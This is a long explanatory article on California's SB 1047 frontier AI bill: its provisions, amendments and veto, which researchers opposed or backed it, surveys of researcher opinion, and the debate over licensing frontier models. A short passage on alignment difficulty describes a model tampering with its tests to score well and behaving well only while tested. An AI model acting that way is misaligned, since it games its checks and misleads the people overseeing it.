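# Prominent machine learning researchers who opposed frontier AI safety bills

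## SB 1047, frontier licensing and what alignment difficulty means

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. SB 1047 covered the development of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, while other states were mostly writing laws about uses of AI, such as automated decisions about people or undisclosed chatbots. Kohler (2024) noted in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that no other state measure on AI had caused as much controversy.

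Some of the best-known critics were machine learning researchers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. Andrew Ng co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the creation of ImageNet, the labelled image collection behind much of modern computer vision. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-founded the data company Databricks, and Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning for free. They worried most about the bill's effects on universities, startups and open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. According to Kohler, Li warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development".

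Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill. So did Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and considered it light-touch because it let developers write their own safety plans. He also argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm because nobody can recall their files once they are published.

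Part of the dispute was over what kind of law SB 1047 was. A licensing rule forbids a developer to train or release a model without a public authority's permission, much as a drug regulator must approve a medicine before anyone sells it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a licensing agency to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and the idea affected how people received later proposals. Under developer liability, a company can train and release a model without permission but must answer in court for harm done with or by it. California already had a general liability rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, lists as existing law the Civil Code rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

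### What the final text required

The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The smallest computing cluster the bill defined as large, with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing used to train any model then in existence, and noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25.

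A developer could also come under the law by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could adjust the two operation counts, but the dollar amounts rose only with inflation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who backed the bill, concluded in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that the dollar floors would soon become the limits that mattered, because computing gets cheaper, and that the agency could therefore in effect raise the thresholds but never lower them.

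The bill was less clear about who was responsible for cheaper fine-tunes than the summaries suggest. Mowshowitz read it as placing no duties on the small fine-tuner and leaving the original developer responsible. But the enrolled definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy below the operations limit only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the cheaper ones altogether. This looks like a drafting error, and other clauses suggest the opposite, since the developer's safety plan had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

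SB 1047's main duties were all meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as did other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. These exclusions put into the bill a version of what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and public information already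 allow.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the protections, the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put a senior employee in charge of compliance and publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full text.

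Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to put safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, make the model's actions traceable to the model. Afterwards, the developer had to provide a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, have an outside firm carry out a yearly audit from January 2026, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

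Full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any copies or derivatives the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters had a separate duty. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to establish the customer's identity and purpose, and be able to switch off the machines involved, whoever had made the model.

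The bill's general standard was reasonable care, meaning what a prudent person would do to avoid foreseeable harm, not a guarantee of safety. To judge a developer's care, a court was to consider the quality of its protocol, whether the company had followed it, how both compared with the practice of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated risks. None of these factors was conclusive. One clause, however, prohibited release where there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without mentioning the care taken. Under a strict reading, a developer who had been careful but misjudged the risk could be in breach, though courts would probably have read the clause together with the rest of the bill.

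The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for court orders. Civil penalties were available only where a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million floor. Damages had no such cap, and lawsuits under other laws remained possible. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that a careless developer would already face ruinous suits after a catastrophe, so the bill mainly added transparency, through a published plan against which to judge the company's conduct. His argument relies on a forecast of how courts would treat AI cases, but much of the bill does consist of requirements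 to write things down and show them to others.

The bill protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. This protection also covered contractors, as well as unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It applied even to a model below the thresholds if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to the person who had raised one.

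The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing and be housed at the University of California if possible. The bill itself only set up a 14-member consortium to deliver a framework for the cluster by January 2026, and even that would take effect only if the legislature funded it. For the academics who worried about the bill, the benefit to universities depended on a future budget, while the duties on developers were firm.

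### The versions of the bill

SB 1047 was amended repeatedly, so a criticism that was accurate one month can be out of date the next. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve printed versions, and Legiplex, a service that tracks legislation, gives the votes between them. The two committee analyses show how the bill stood in March and in June. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* covers the August changes. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, so his explanations are those of an advocate, but the main changes he lists appear in the enrolled text.

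| Date in 2024 | Stage | State of the text, or what changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, 20 March | Introduction; first amendment | As of 20 March: covers models above 10^26 operations or with similar expected performance, with no cost floor. Before training, a developer either certifies under penalty of perjury that it can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or adopts safeguards that include a "kill switch". It must not begin training if an unreasonable risk remains. A new Frontier Model Division oversees developers. | Senate Judiciary Committee |
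| 8 April to 5 June | Five amendments; Senate passes the bill 32–1 on 21 May | By 5 June: the $100 million floor is in, and the similar-performance test is gone. A "limited duty exemption" replaces the earlier safety determination, with "reasonable assurance" as its standard. Shutdown covers copies on machines held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models under standard, non-negotiated licences. | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
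| 20 June | Assembly privacy committee's amendments | Ends the limited duty exemption and the ban on beginning risky training. Limits shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controls. Sets the fine-tuning line at 3 × 10^25 operations. Requires an accredited auditor's certificate before release from 2028. Puts a five-member board over the Division. Keeps the penalty of perjury. | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
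| 3 July | Amendment after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's 9–1 vote | Wiener had agreed to rework enforcement and whistleblower protection with this committee. | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; Legiplex |
| 19 August | Amendments announced on 15 August | Removes the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. Changes "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Adds the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Limits civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. Requires publication of redacted protocols. Drops uniform price lists. Enlarges the board to nine. | Calvin |
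| 22 August | Last amendment, on the Assembly floor | Final text, as described above. | Legiplex; California Legislature |
| 28 and 29 August | Final votes | Assembly 48–16; Senate 30–9. | Legiplex |
| 9 and 29 September | Presentation to the governor; veto | The bill does not become law. | Legiplex |

The spring versions of the bill had a defect that its supporters later conceded. A developer who wanted the exemption had to give assurance about a model's capabilities before training it, when there was nothing to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the Assembly committee quoted the complaint and removed the exemption. The committee also reasoned that if the law's premise was that models above a certain size are risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

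The June amendments made some parts of the bill stricter and clarified others. The old text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which the committee thought might mean only that they should try not to, and the new text prohibited it. The committee also closed a gap that would have let a company copy its own model onto other hardware and call the copy an exempt derivative. It tightened the exemption for harms that would have been nearly as easy to cause without the model, because a stabbing spree by a robot might otherwise be exempt on the basis that the robot's maker could have used a knife. The audit certificate also made the bill stricter.

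The committee insisted that SB 1047 "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". In the strict sense it was right, since no version made a developer wait for a public authority's permission. But from 2028 the June text would have barred release without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, which in practice comes close to a licence issued by a private firm. The final text required yearly audits but let developers release models without an auditor's approval. The case for calling the bill licensing was therefore stronger in July than in September.

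The shutdown provision caused the most alarm among people who work with open models. By 5 June it already applied only to machines held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an awkwardly drafted exception that the Chamber of Commerce called hard to interpret. The 20 June text dropped the exception and covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the provision did not cover a model running on a stranger's computer. Another line of the same definition still mentioned "a covered model" without referring to control, which left some room for doubt. By August, that line also referred to control.

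From March until mid-August, a company officer who knowingly certified something false under the bill risked criminal prosecution for perjury. An honest mistake was never perjury, and the spring versions expressly allowed for good-faith errors that the developer reported promptly. In August the certifications became "statements of compliance". Tech Policy Press, which tracked the bill, described this as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. Calvin said that the bill now created no new criminal liability, and that existing law on false documents would apply to the statements.

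The August amendments weakened the bill in some ways and strengthened it in another. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought they weakened it, while the amendments made it more likely to pass the Assembly. Reasonable care is a looser standard than reasonable assurance, although the June text had already specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The limit on penalties took away one of the attorney general's means of punishing violations before any harm or imminent danger. But developers would now have to publish redacted versions of their protocols as well as send them to a state office, as the earlier text required. Many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which then gave the bill measured support. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

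### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the final text of SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. In May the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1. The final text was milder on most of the points critics had raised, yet eight more senators voted against it, which suggests that the summer's campaign against the bill influenced some of them.

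Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting among other things that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. The legislature did not override him, which would have taken two thirds of each house. In the 80-seat Assembly that is 54 votes, six more than the bill had won. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

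### Alignment difficulty and the central question

The dispute over clauses reflects a technical disagreement about alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make a capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The problem arises because developers train a model by rewarding results that score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and a model can score well without doing what they intended. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests.

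People who think alignment is fairly easy regard faults in a model's behaviour as ordinary engineering problems that show up in use and that engineers then fix, as they did with early aircraft. People who think alignment is hard expect these faults to become harder to find as models improve, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards. They think a developer might follow all the customary safety practices and still release something dangerous. Many positions lie between these two, and a researcher can think alignment is fairly easy for today's systems but will be harder for their successors.

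The difficulty of alignment is relevant to only part of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The clauses on weapons and cyberattacks deal largely with misuse, which is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Even if it is easy to train a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, people can download the weights and train the refusals away. The clause on autonomous crime is the closest to the alignment problem, but even there a person may have started the system on purpose. A researcher who opposed the bill because they thought alignment was easy would therefore also need a reason to discount misuse, for instance that the marginal risk is small.

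A researcher could think alignment is very hard and still oppose SB 1047, judging that a state legislature was the wrong body to deal with it or that the bill's burden would fall on the wrong people. Kohler identified three premises on which supporters and opponents disagreed: whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk at all, whether the federal government was likely to act in time, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse. Only the first is about how dangerous the technology is, while the other two concern institutions.

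LeCun, Ng, Li, Stoica and Howard may have opposed these rules because they believe AI is easy to keep safe, or because they hold a different view of what regulation can do and whom it hurts. One person can hold both views, and they interact, since someone who expects little danger will accept less of a burden to prevent it. We can partly separate them by supposing that alignment is hard and checking whether an argument against the bill still holds. If it does, the disagreement is about law; otherwise, the argument depended on a low estimate of the difficulty.

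## Who opposed SB 1047 and how much of the field they spoke for

LeCun, Ng, Li, Stoica and Howard opposed SB 1047 at different times, while the bill kept changing. LeCun objected throughout the summer. In June 2024 he asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as Lovely (2024) recounted in The Nation. In a 12 July post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he praised an argument by Ng and predicted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that he was still rebuking the bill's supporters after both houses had passed the final text. Before the Assembly's vote, KQED quoted Ng asking whether startups should be hiring lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Fortune published Li's essay against the bill on 6 August. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, quotes Howard on the bill's "undue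 burdens on AI development" in its list of opponents, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Stoica signed an open letter asking Newsom to veto the bill.

Li's essay came out nine days before Wiener announced the August amendments, so she was writing about the July text. The harm she expected to open-source developers and academic research does not obviously depend on what the amendments removed, but the essay doesn't show what she thought of the version that reached the governor. LeCun and Stoica asked for a veto of that version.

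Statements by organisations are weaker evidence of what researchers thought. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against the bill, and that more than 130 startup founders signed a separate letter with the startup investor Y Combinator. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include IBM and Stability AI, published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Researchers at these companies did not necessarily agree, and some Google and Meta staff publicly backed the bill. A group of University of California researchers issued their own statement, mainly about the state of AI safety science.

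### The letter asking for a veto

The *Open Letter* to Newsom had 228 numbered signatures in a copy last updated on 16 September 2024 (misprinted as 2023). Its signers said they supported "thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence, but argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses. They made no claim about how dangerous AI is or how hard it is to align.

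Most of the signers came from business. Going by the titles they gave, nearly 100 were founders or senior executives, about 18 were investors and about 14 worked for policy organisations, including five for the Abundance Institute. Only 21 gave a university position, about 9 percent of the list. Four people appear twice, so the list has 224 distinct signers. These counts are approximate, because some signers gave only "Mr" or "Dr" and others belong in two groups. Stoica signed as a Berkeley professor without mentioning Databricks, and LeCun signed as a New York University professor without mentioning Meta.

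| Signers by stated title | Letter asking for a veto | Academics' letter in support |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 9 | 29 |
| Lecturers and postdoctoral researchers | 1 | 7 |
| Students | 8 | 37 |
| Other university staff | 3 | 8 |
| Founders and senior executives | nearly 100 | none |
| Investors | about 18 | none |
| Staff of policy organisations | about 14 | none |
| Engineers, company researchers and others | the remainder | none |
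| Numbered or listed signatures | 228 | 81 |

The nine professors are Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, LeCun and Julian Togelius of New York University, William Wang of UC Santa Barbara, Xin Eric Wang of UC Santa Cruz, and Zhiyu Chen of the University of Texas at Dallas. Li, Ng and Howard are not on the list.

Counting only professors leaves out accomplished researchers who work for companies. Lukasz Kaiser signed as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Seven signers worked at Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models. Oleksii Kuchaiev listed his job as director of AI model alignment at Nvidia, so at least one opponent of the bill worked on alignment professionally.

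Signers could add a message to the governor, and the reasons they gave varied widely. Brian Holtz, a software engineer at Walmart, predicted that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". Zachary Kallenborn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the risks were "worth worry" but wanted researchers to characterise them better before anyone regulated them. Only three of the nine professors left a message. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source development, which he said AI research needs, "including work on AI safety". Ganguli wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and William Wang expected University of California campuses to divert resources from teaching and research. None of the three said that AI was safe. People write to a governor to persuade him, so the messages are weak evidence of what the professors privately believed, but they give no reason to assume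 that the professors signed because they saw little danger.

### The academics and laboratory employees in favour

The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August 2024, urged state leaders to back the bill. Its signatories were three computer scientists and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. After the bill passed, all four also signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which had 81 signatories.

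Fifteen of the 29 professors on that list gave a title in computing, AI or statistics. Besides Russell, Hinton and Bengio, they include the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu and Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on detecting faked images. Five gave a title in law, and the remaining nine include a physicist, a mathematician and a philosopher. Nearly half of all signatories were doctoral students.

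Supporters therefore had more professors than opponents, by 29 to 9, or by 15 to 9 excluding supporters without a technical title. These counts are weak evidence of the balance of opinion in the field, because the organisers recruited from different groups. One letter was explicitly for academics, while anybody could sign the other. Local networks also mattered. By their stated affiliations, 28 of the 81 supporters were at Berkeley, where Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group on AI safety. The first three signatories of the veto letter are also Berkeley professors, so computer scientists disagreed even within one university.

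The academics who supported the bill differed in their reasons, as the opponents did. They wrote that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", but they agreed that future systems might enable mass harm.

A third list came from inside the industry. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working on the alignment of future, more capable systems, was one of the signers. Hinton signed this statement as well, so the lists overlap and adding them up would count some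 people more than once.

### What surveys of researchers can show

LeCun claimed that the "overwhelming majority of AI scientists" agreed with Li. In his published reply to her, Bengio (2024) claimed that "many experts in the field" agreed with him. A few dozen signatures are enough to support Bengio's claim, but LeCun's is about most of a very large group. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) gives an idea of how large that group is. To find people to survey, the team at University College London collected AI papers posted to one online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. Those papers had 165,226 different authors. The two letters had 102 university signers, equal to less than 0.1% of that number.

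The UCL survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047. The team invited 99,516 of the authors. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire, and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 percent of the people invited. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States. The paper reports no question about the bill, but two of its questions are closely related to the dispute.

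Two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for those systems' real-world impacts. Agreeing did not necessarily mean supporting developer liability, because the statement did not mention courts or penalties, and "people who create AI systems" could include a company that builds a medical product on somebody else's model. Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted responsibility to lie with companies of that kind. Most respondents also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, a term the survey team deliberately left undefined. A researcher could consistently hold both views and either support or oppose the bill.

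O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers were about existential risk and 4.0 percent about alignment and control, compared with 10.6 percent about malicious use and 9.9 percent about other misuse. An opponent of SB 1047 could fairly point out that catastrophe was not most researchers' main worry, but someone who worries most about misinformation may still want a law against helping people build biological weapons. The survey also found that 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

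A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office cited an older survey as background to SB 1047, saying that 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to have higher priority and 73 percent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI and dangerous groups. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023, questioning 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Wiener had not yet introduced the bill, so the survey could not have asked about it. The 70 percent figure comes from a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. A person can want more money for research without wanting new duties on developers, so an opponent of the bill such as LeCun could have given the same answer.

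In the same survey, Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a short statement of the alignment problem. Of the respondents, 54 percent called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, though respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. If most researchers did oppose SB 1047, the reason was probably not a shared belief that alignment is easy. Respondents were divided on the pace of progress, with 35 percent saying they would feel more optimistic about humanity's future if progress were slower over the next five years, 39 percent if it were faster and 27 percent if it stayed at the current speed.

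Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* and other critiques attack this survey for its questions about human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treated researchers as forecasters and that the organisation behind it, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues tried several wordings of the extinction question and got broadly similar answers, with medians of 5 or 10 percent. The objection about forecasting does not apply to the 70 percent figure, which comes from a question about priorities. Self-selection is a problem for both surveys, since people with strong feelings about AI's risks may be more likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own survey, while Grace and colleagues checked for it and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

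O'Donovan and colleagues describe a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 250 AI researchers gave their views on laws for AI that has experiences of its own. On average they were almost exactly neutral about governments regulating now, and they clearly rejected never regulating. That pattern would fit a field in which many people accept regulation in principle but disagree about when it should begin, although answers about AI consciousness may not apply to SB 1047, a bill about weapons and cyberattacks.

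The polls that asked about SB 1047 by name surveyed the public rather than AI researchers. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, questioned 1,000 Californians on 9 July 2024, and AIPI (2024) reported 59 percent for the bill and 20 percent against. Among respondents who worked in tech, 64 percent were for it and 17 percent against, and Wiener's office also cited tech workers' support. However, most tech workers are not AI researchers, and a subgroup of a sample this small has a wide margin of error. The wording of the polls is another difficulty. Before asking voters' opinion, the *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) told them that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. After complaints about the earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with an economist who opposed the bill, and reported that more than six in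 ten voters still supported it.

None of these surveys asked AI researchers about SB 1047, so LeCun had no measurement to support his claim of an "overwhelming majority". It is also unclear what such a majority would have agreed on. Li argued both that policy should "set appropriate restrictions" on AI and that this bill would harm universities and small companies, and a researcher could easily accept the first claim and doubt the second. Leading researchers were on both sides, and those who opposed the bill were too numerous to be called a fringe. The surveys make it unlikely that nearly everyone in the field agreed with them, but a narrower majority may have.

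## Licences for training or releasing frontier models

Airlines, banks and power stations already need licences, which require a company to justify an activity before starting it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest early description of such a system for AI. The white paper's 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

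Anderljung and colleagues considered licences at two points. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new frontier model widely, and would have to show that it had met set safety standards. These would include testing the model for dangerous capabilities, testing how reliably it does what its developers intend, and giving outside experts enough time and access to check. A development licence would come before training, when there is no model to test, so the authority would judge the company on whether it could protect the model against theft, kept a register of risks and incidents, and had assessed the planned training run. They thought a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies already use models internally by then. They compared licensing development to the American rules that require people who hold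 dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections even if they never sell anything.

If the authority refused a licence, the model would stay off the market. The authority could also revoke a licence later. Under other forms of regulation, the developer decides whether to release the model.

| Instrument | What the developer must do before release | Who judges, and when | If the developer falls short |
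|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply, with evidence of safety | The authority, before release | The model stays unreleased |
| Liability | Nothing specific, though fear of lawsuits encourages care | A court, usually after harm | The developer pays damages |
| Registration | Notify the authority that the model exists | The authority checks only that the entry is complete | A penalty for not registering |
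| Disclosure | Publish safety plans or test results | Customers, researchers and the press, at any time | A penalty for silence or false statements |

The product covered by an AI licence would be harder to define than the product covered by a drug licence. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined approval regulation, in which a product must go through a minimum of experiments and the licence depends at least partly on them. They found it a poor fit for frontier AI, and their reasons included the difficulty of defining the product and risks too uncertain for anyone to put probabilities on. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer can fine-tune an approved model or connect it to new tools. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may protect some algorithms or outputs without ruling out licences, but due process would require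 the US government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

### The proposals of 2023

Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 was less definite in his written testimony than in his spoken testimony. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him calling for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration would not let an agency block a model's development or release, so the written proposal left open whether an agency should have that power.

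Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman's testimony, announced their own framework on 8 September, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported. The text from Blumenthal's office proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not set a test for models to pass or specify the grounds for refusing a licence.

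The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, which partly met an objection from critics who wanted tougher rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" for companies that faced no real liability (*The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*).

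Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing than the senators. They thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. GPT-4 would have needed a licence under the senators' framework but probably not under theirs.

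### Howard's case against licensing

Of the five researchers, Howard (2023) made the most developed argument against these proposals, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. His essay, dated 10 July 2023, began as a critical review of the Anderljung paper. Two of that paper's authors gave him drafts before publication, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people inside the company can still study the full model, modify it and use it to build better ones, so their lead over everyone else grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard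 argued, this gap becomes intolerable, and companies, governments and criminals will try to close it by training their own models or by theft, bribery and blackmail. Society would then have both a dangerous concentration of power and the spread of models that the licence was supposed to prevent.

He said that if AI progress stalls, licensing would be unnecessary and might protect some incumbents, which "would be a shame, but we can live with it". His main argument was about a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

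He did assume that the danger comes from people, arguing that a model does no harm until somebody uses it and that training one therefore "cannot be a harmful activity". That is plausible for misuse, but less so for a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, since developers use a model for tests and internal work before they release it. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as a reason for development licences. The first premise also overstates their proposal. No regulator requires proof that a drug or an aircraft can never hurt anyone, and their proposal would allow a model with both dangerous and safe uses to be released with safeguards.

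### Enforcement as training gets cheaper

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments could not enforce licences. Malicious developers would not apply for one, they wrote, so the state would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As better hardware and algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given capability, the monitoring would have to cover more and more people. They pointed out that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

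At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $20 million after three years and a little over $2 million after seven. Language models may not follow the same curve, but the calculation gives an idea of how long a fixed threshold might hold. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that anyone could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models but well behind the frontier, for less than $1 million. Their own figures, 384 graphics processors for 60 days at $1.44 to $4.10 an hour each, give a total of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range.

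Howard added that people could avoid data centres by pooling home computers, as volunteers had done for the scientific projects Folding@home and SETI@home. Preventing that would require surveillance of personal machines, which Shavit himself had called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". However, these projects are only limited precedents, because they divided their work into pieces that each computer could finish alone, while the machines that train a large model must constantly exchange results.

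Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time". Someone could accept this and still support licensing, because a few years could be enough to patch vulnerable software or to make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Anderljung and colleagues recommended alongside regulation. The licence would also cover each new generation of models during the period when only a few companies could afford to train one. How much a person values the delay depends on how much harm they think the newest models could do.

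Both sides also cited the spread of models as evidence. Anderljung and colleagues noted that Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but users posted the weights on several websites within a week of the announcement. Howard thought the ease of copying made control futile, while Anderljung and colleagues saw it as a reason to require good security before training starts. The leak supports both points, since Meta had shared the weights with outsiders and lost control of them almost at once.

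### Concentration of power

The objections that nobody could enforce a licence and that licensing would hand the industry to a few companies are consistent only if the law stops some developers and not others. Howard described roughly that future, in which universities, startups and volunteer groups would obey the law but thieves and hostile governments would not.

He thought a licensing board would invite regulatory capture and would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. Kapoor and Narayanan were more specific about the harm from having only a few models. They argued that a security flaw in one model would affect thousands of applications at once, and that a job applicant might get the same rejection everywhere because every employer used the same system. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may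 talk about, and might influence the opinions of a very large number of users.

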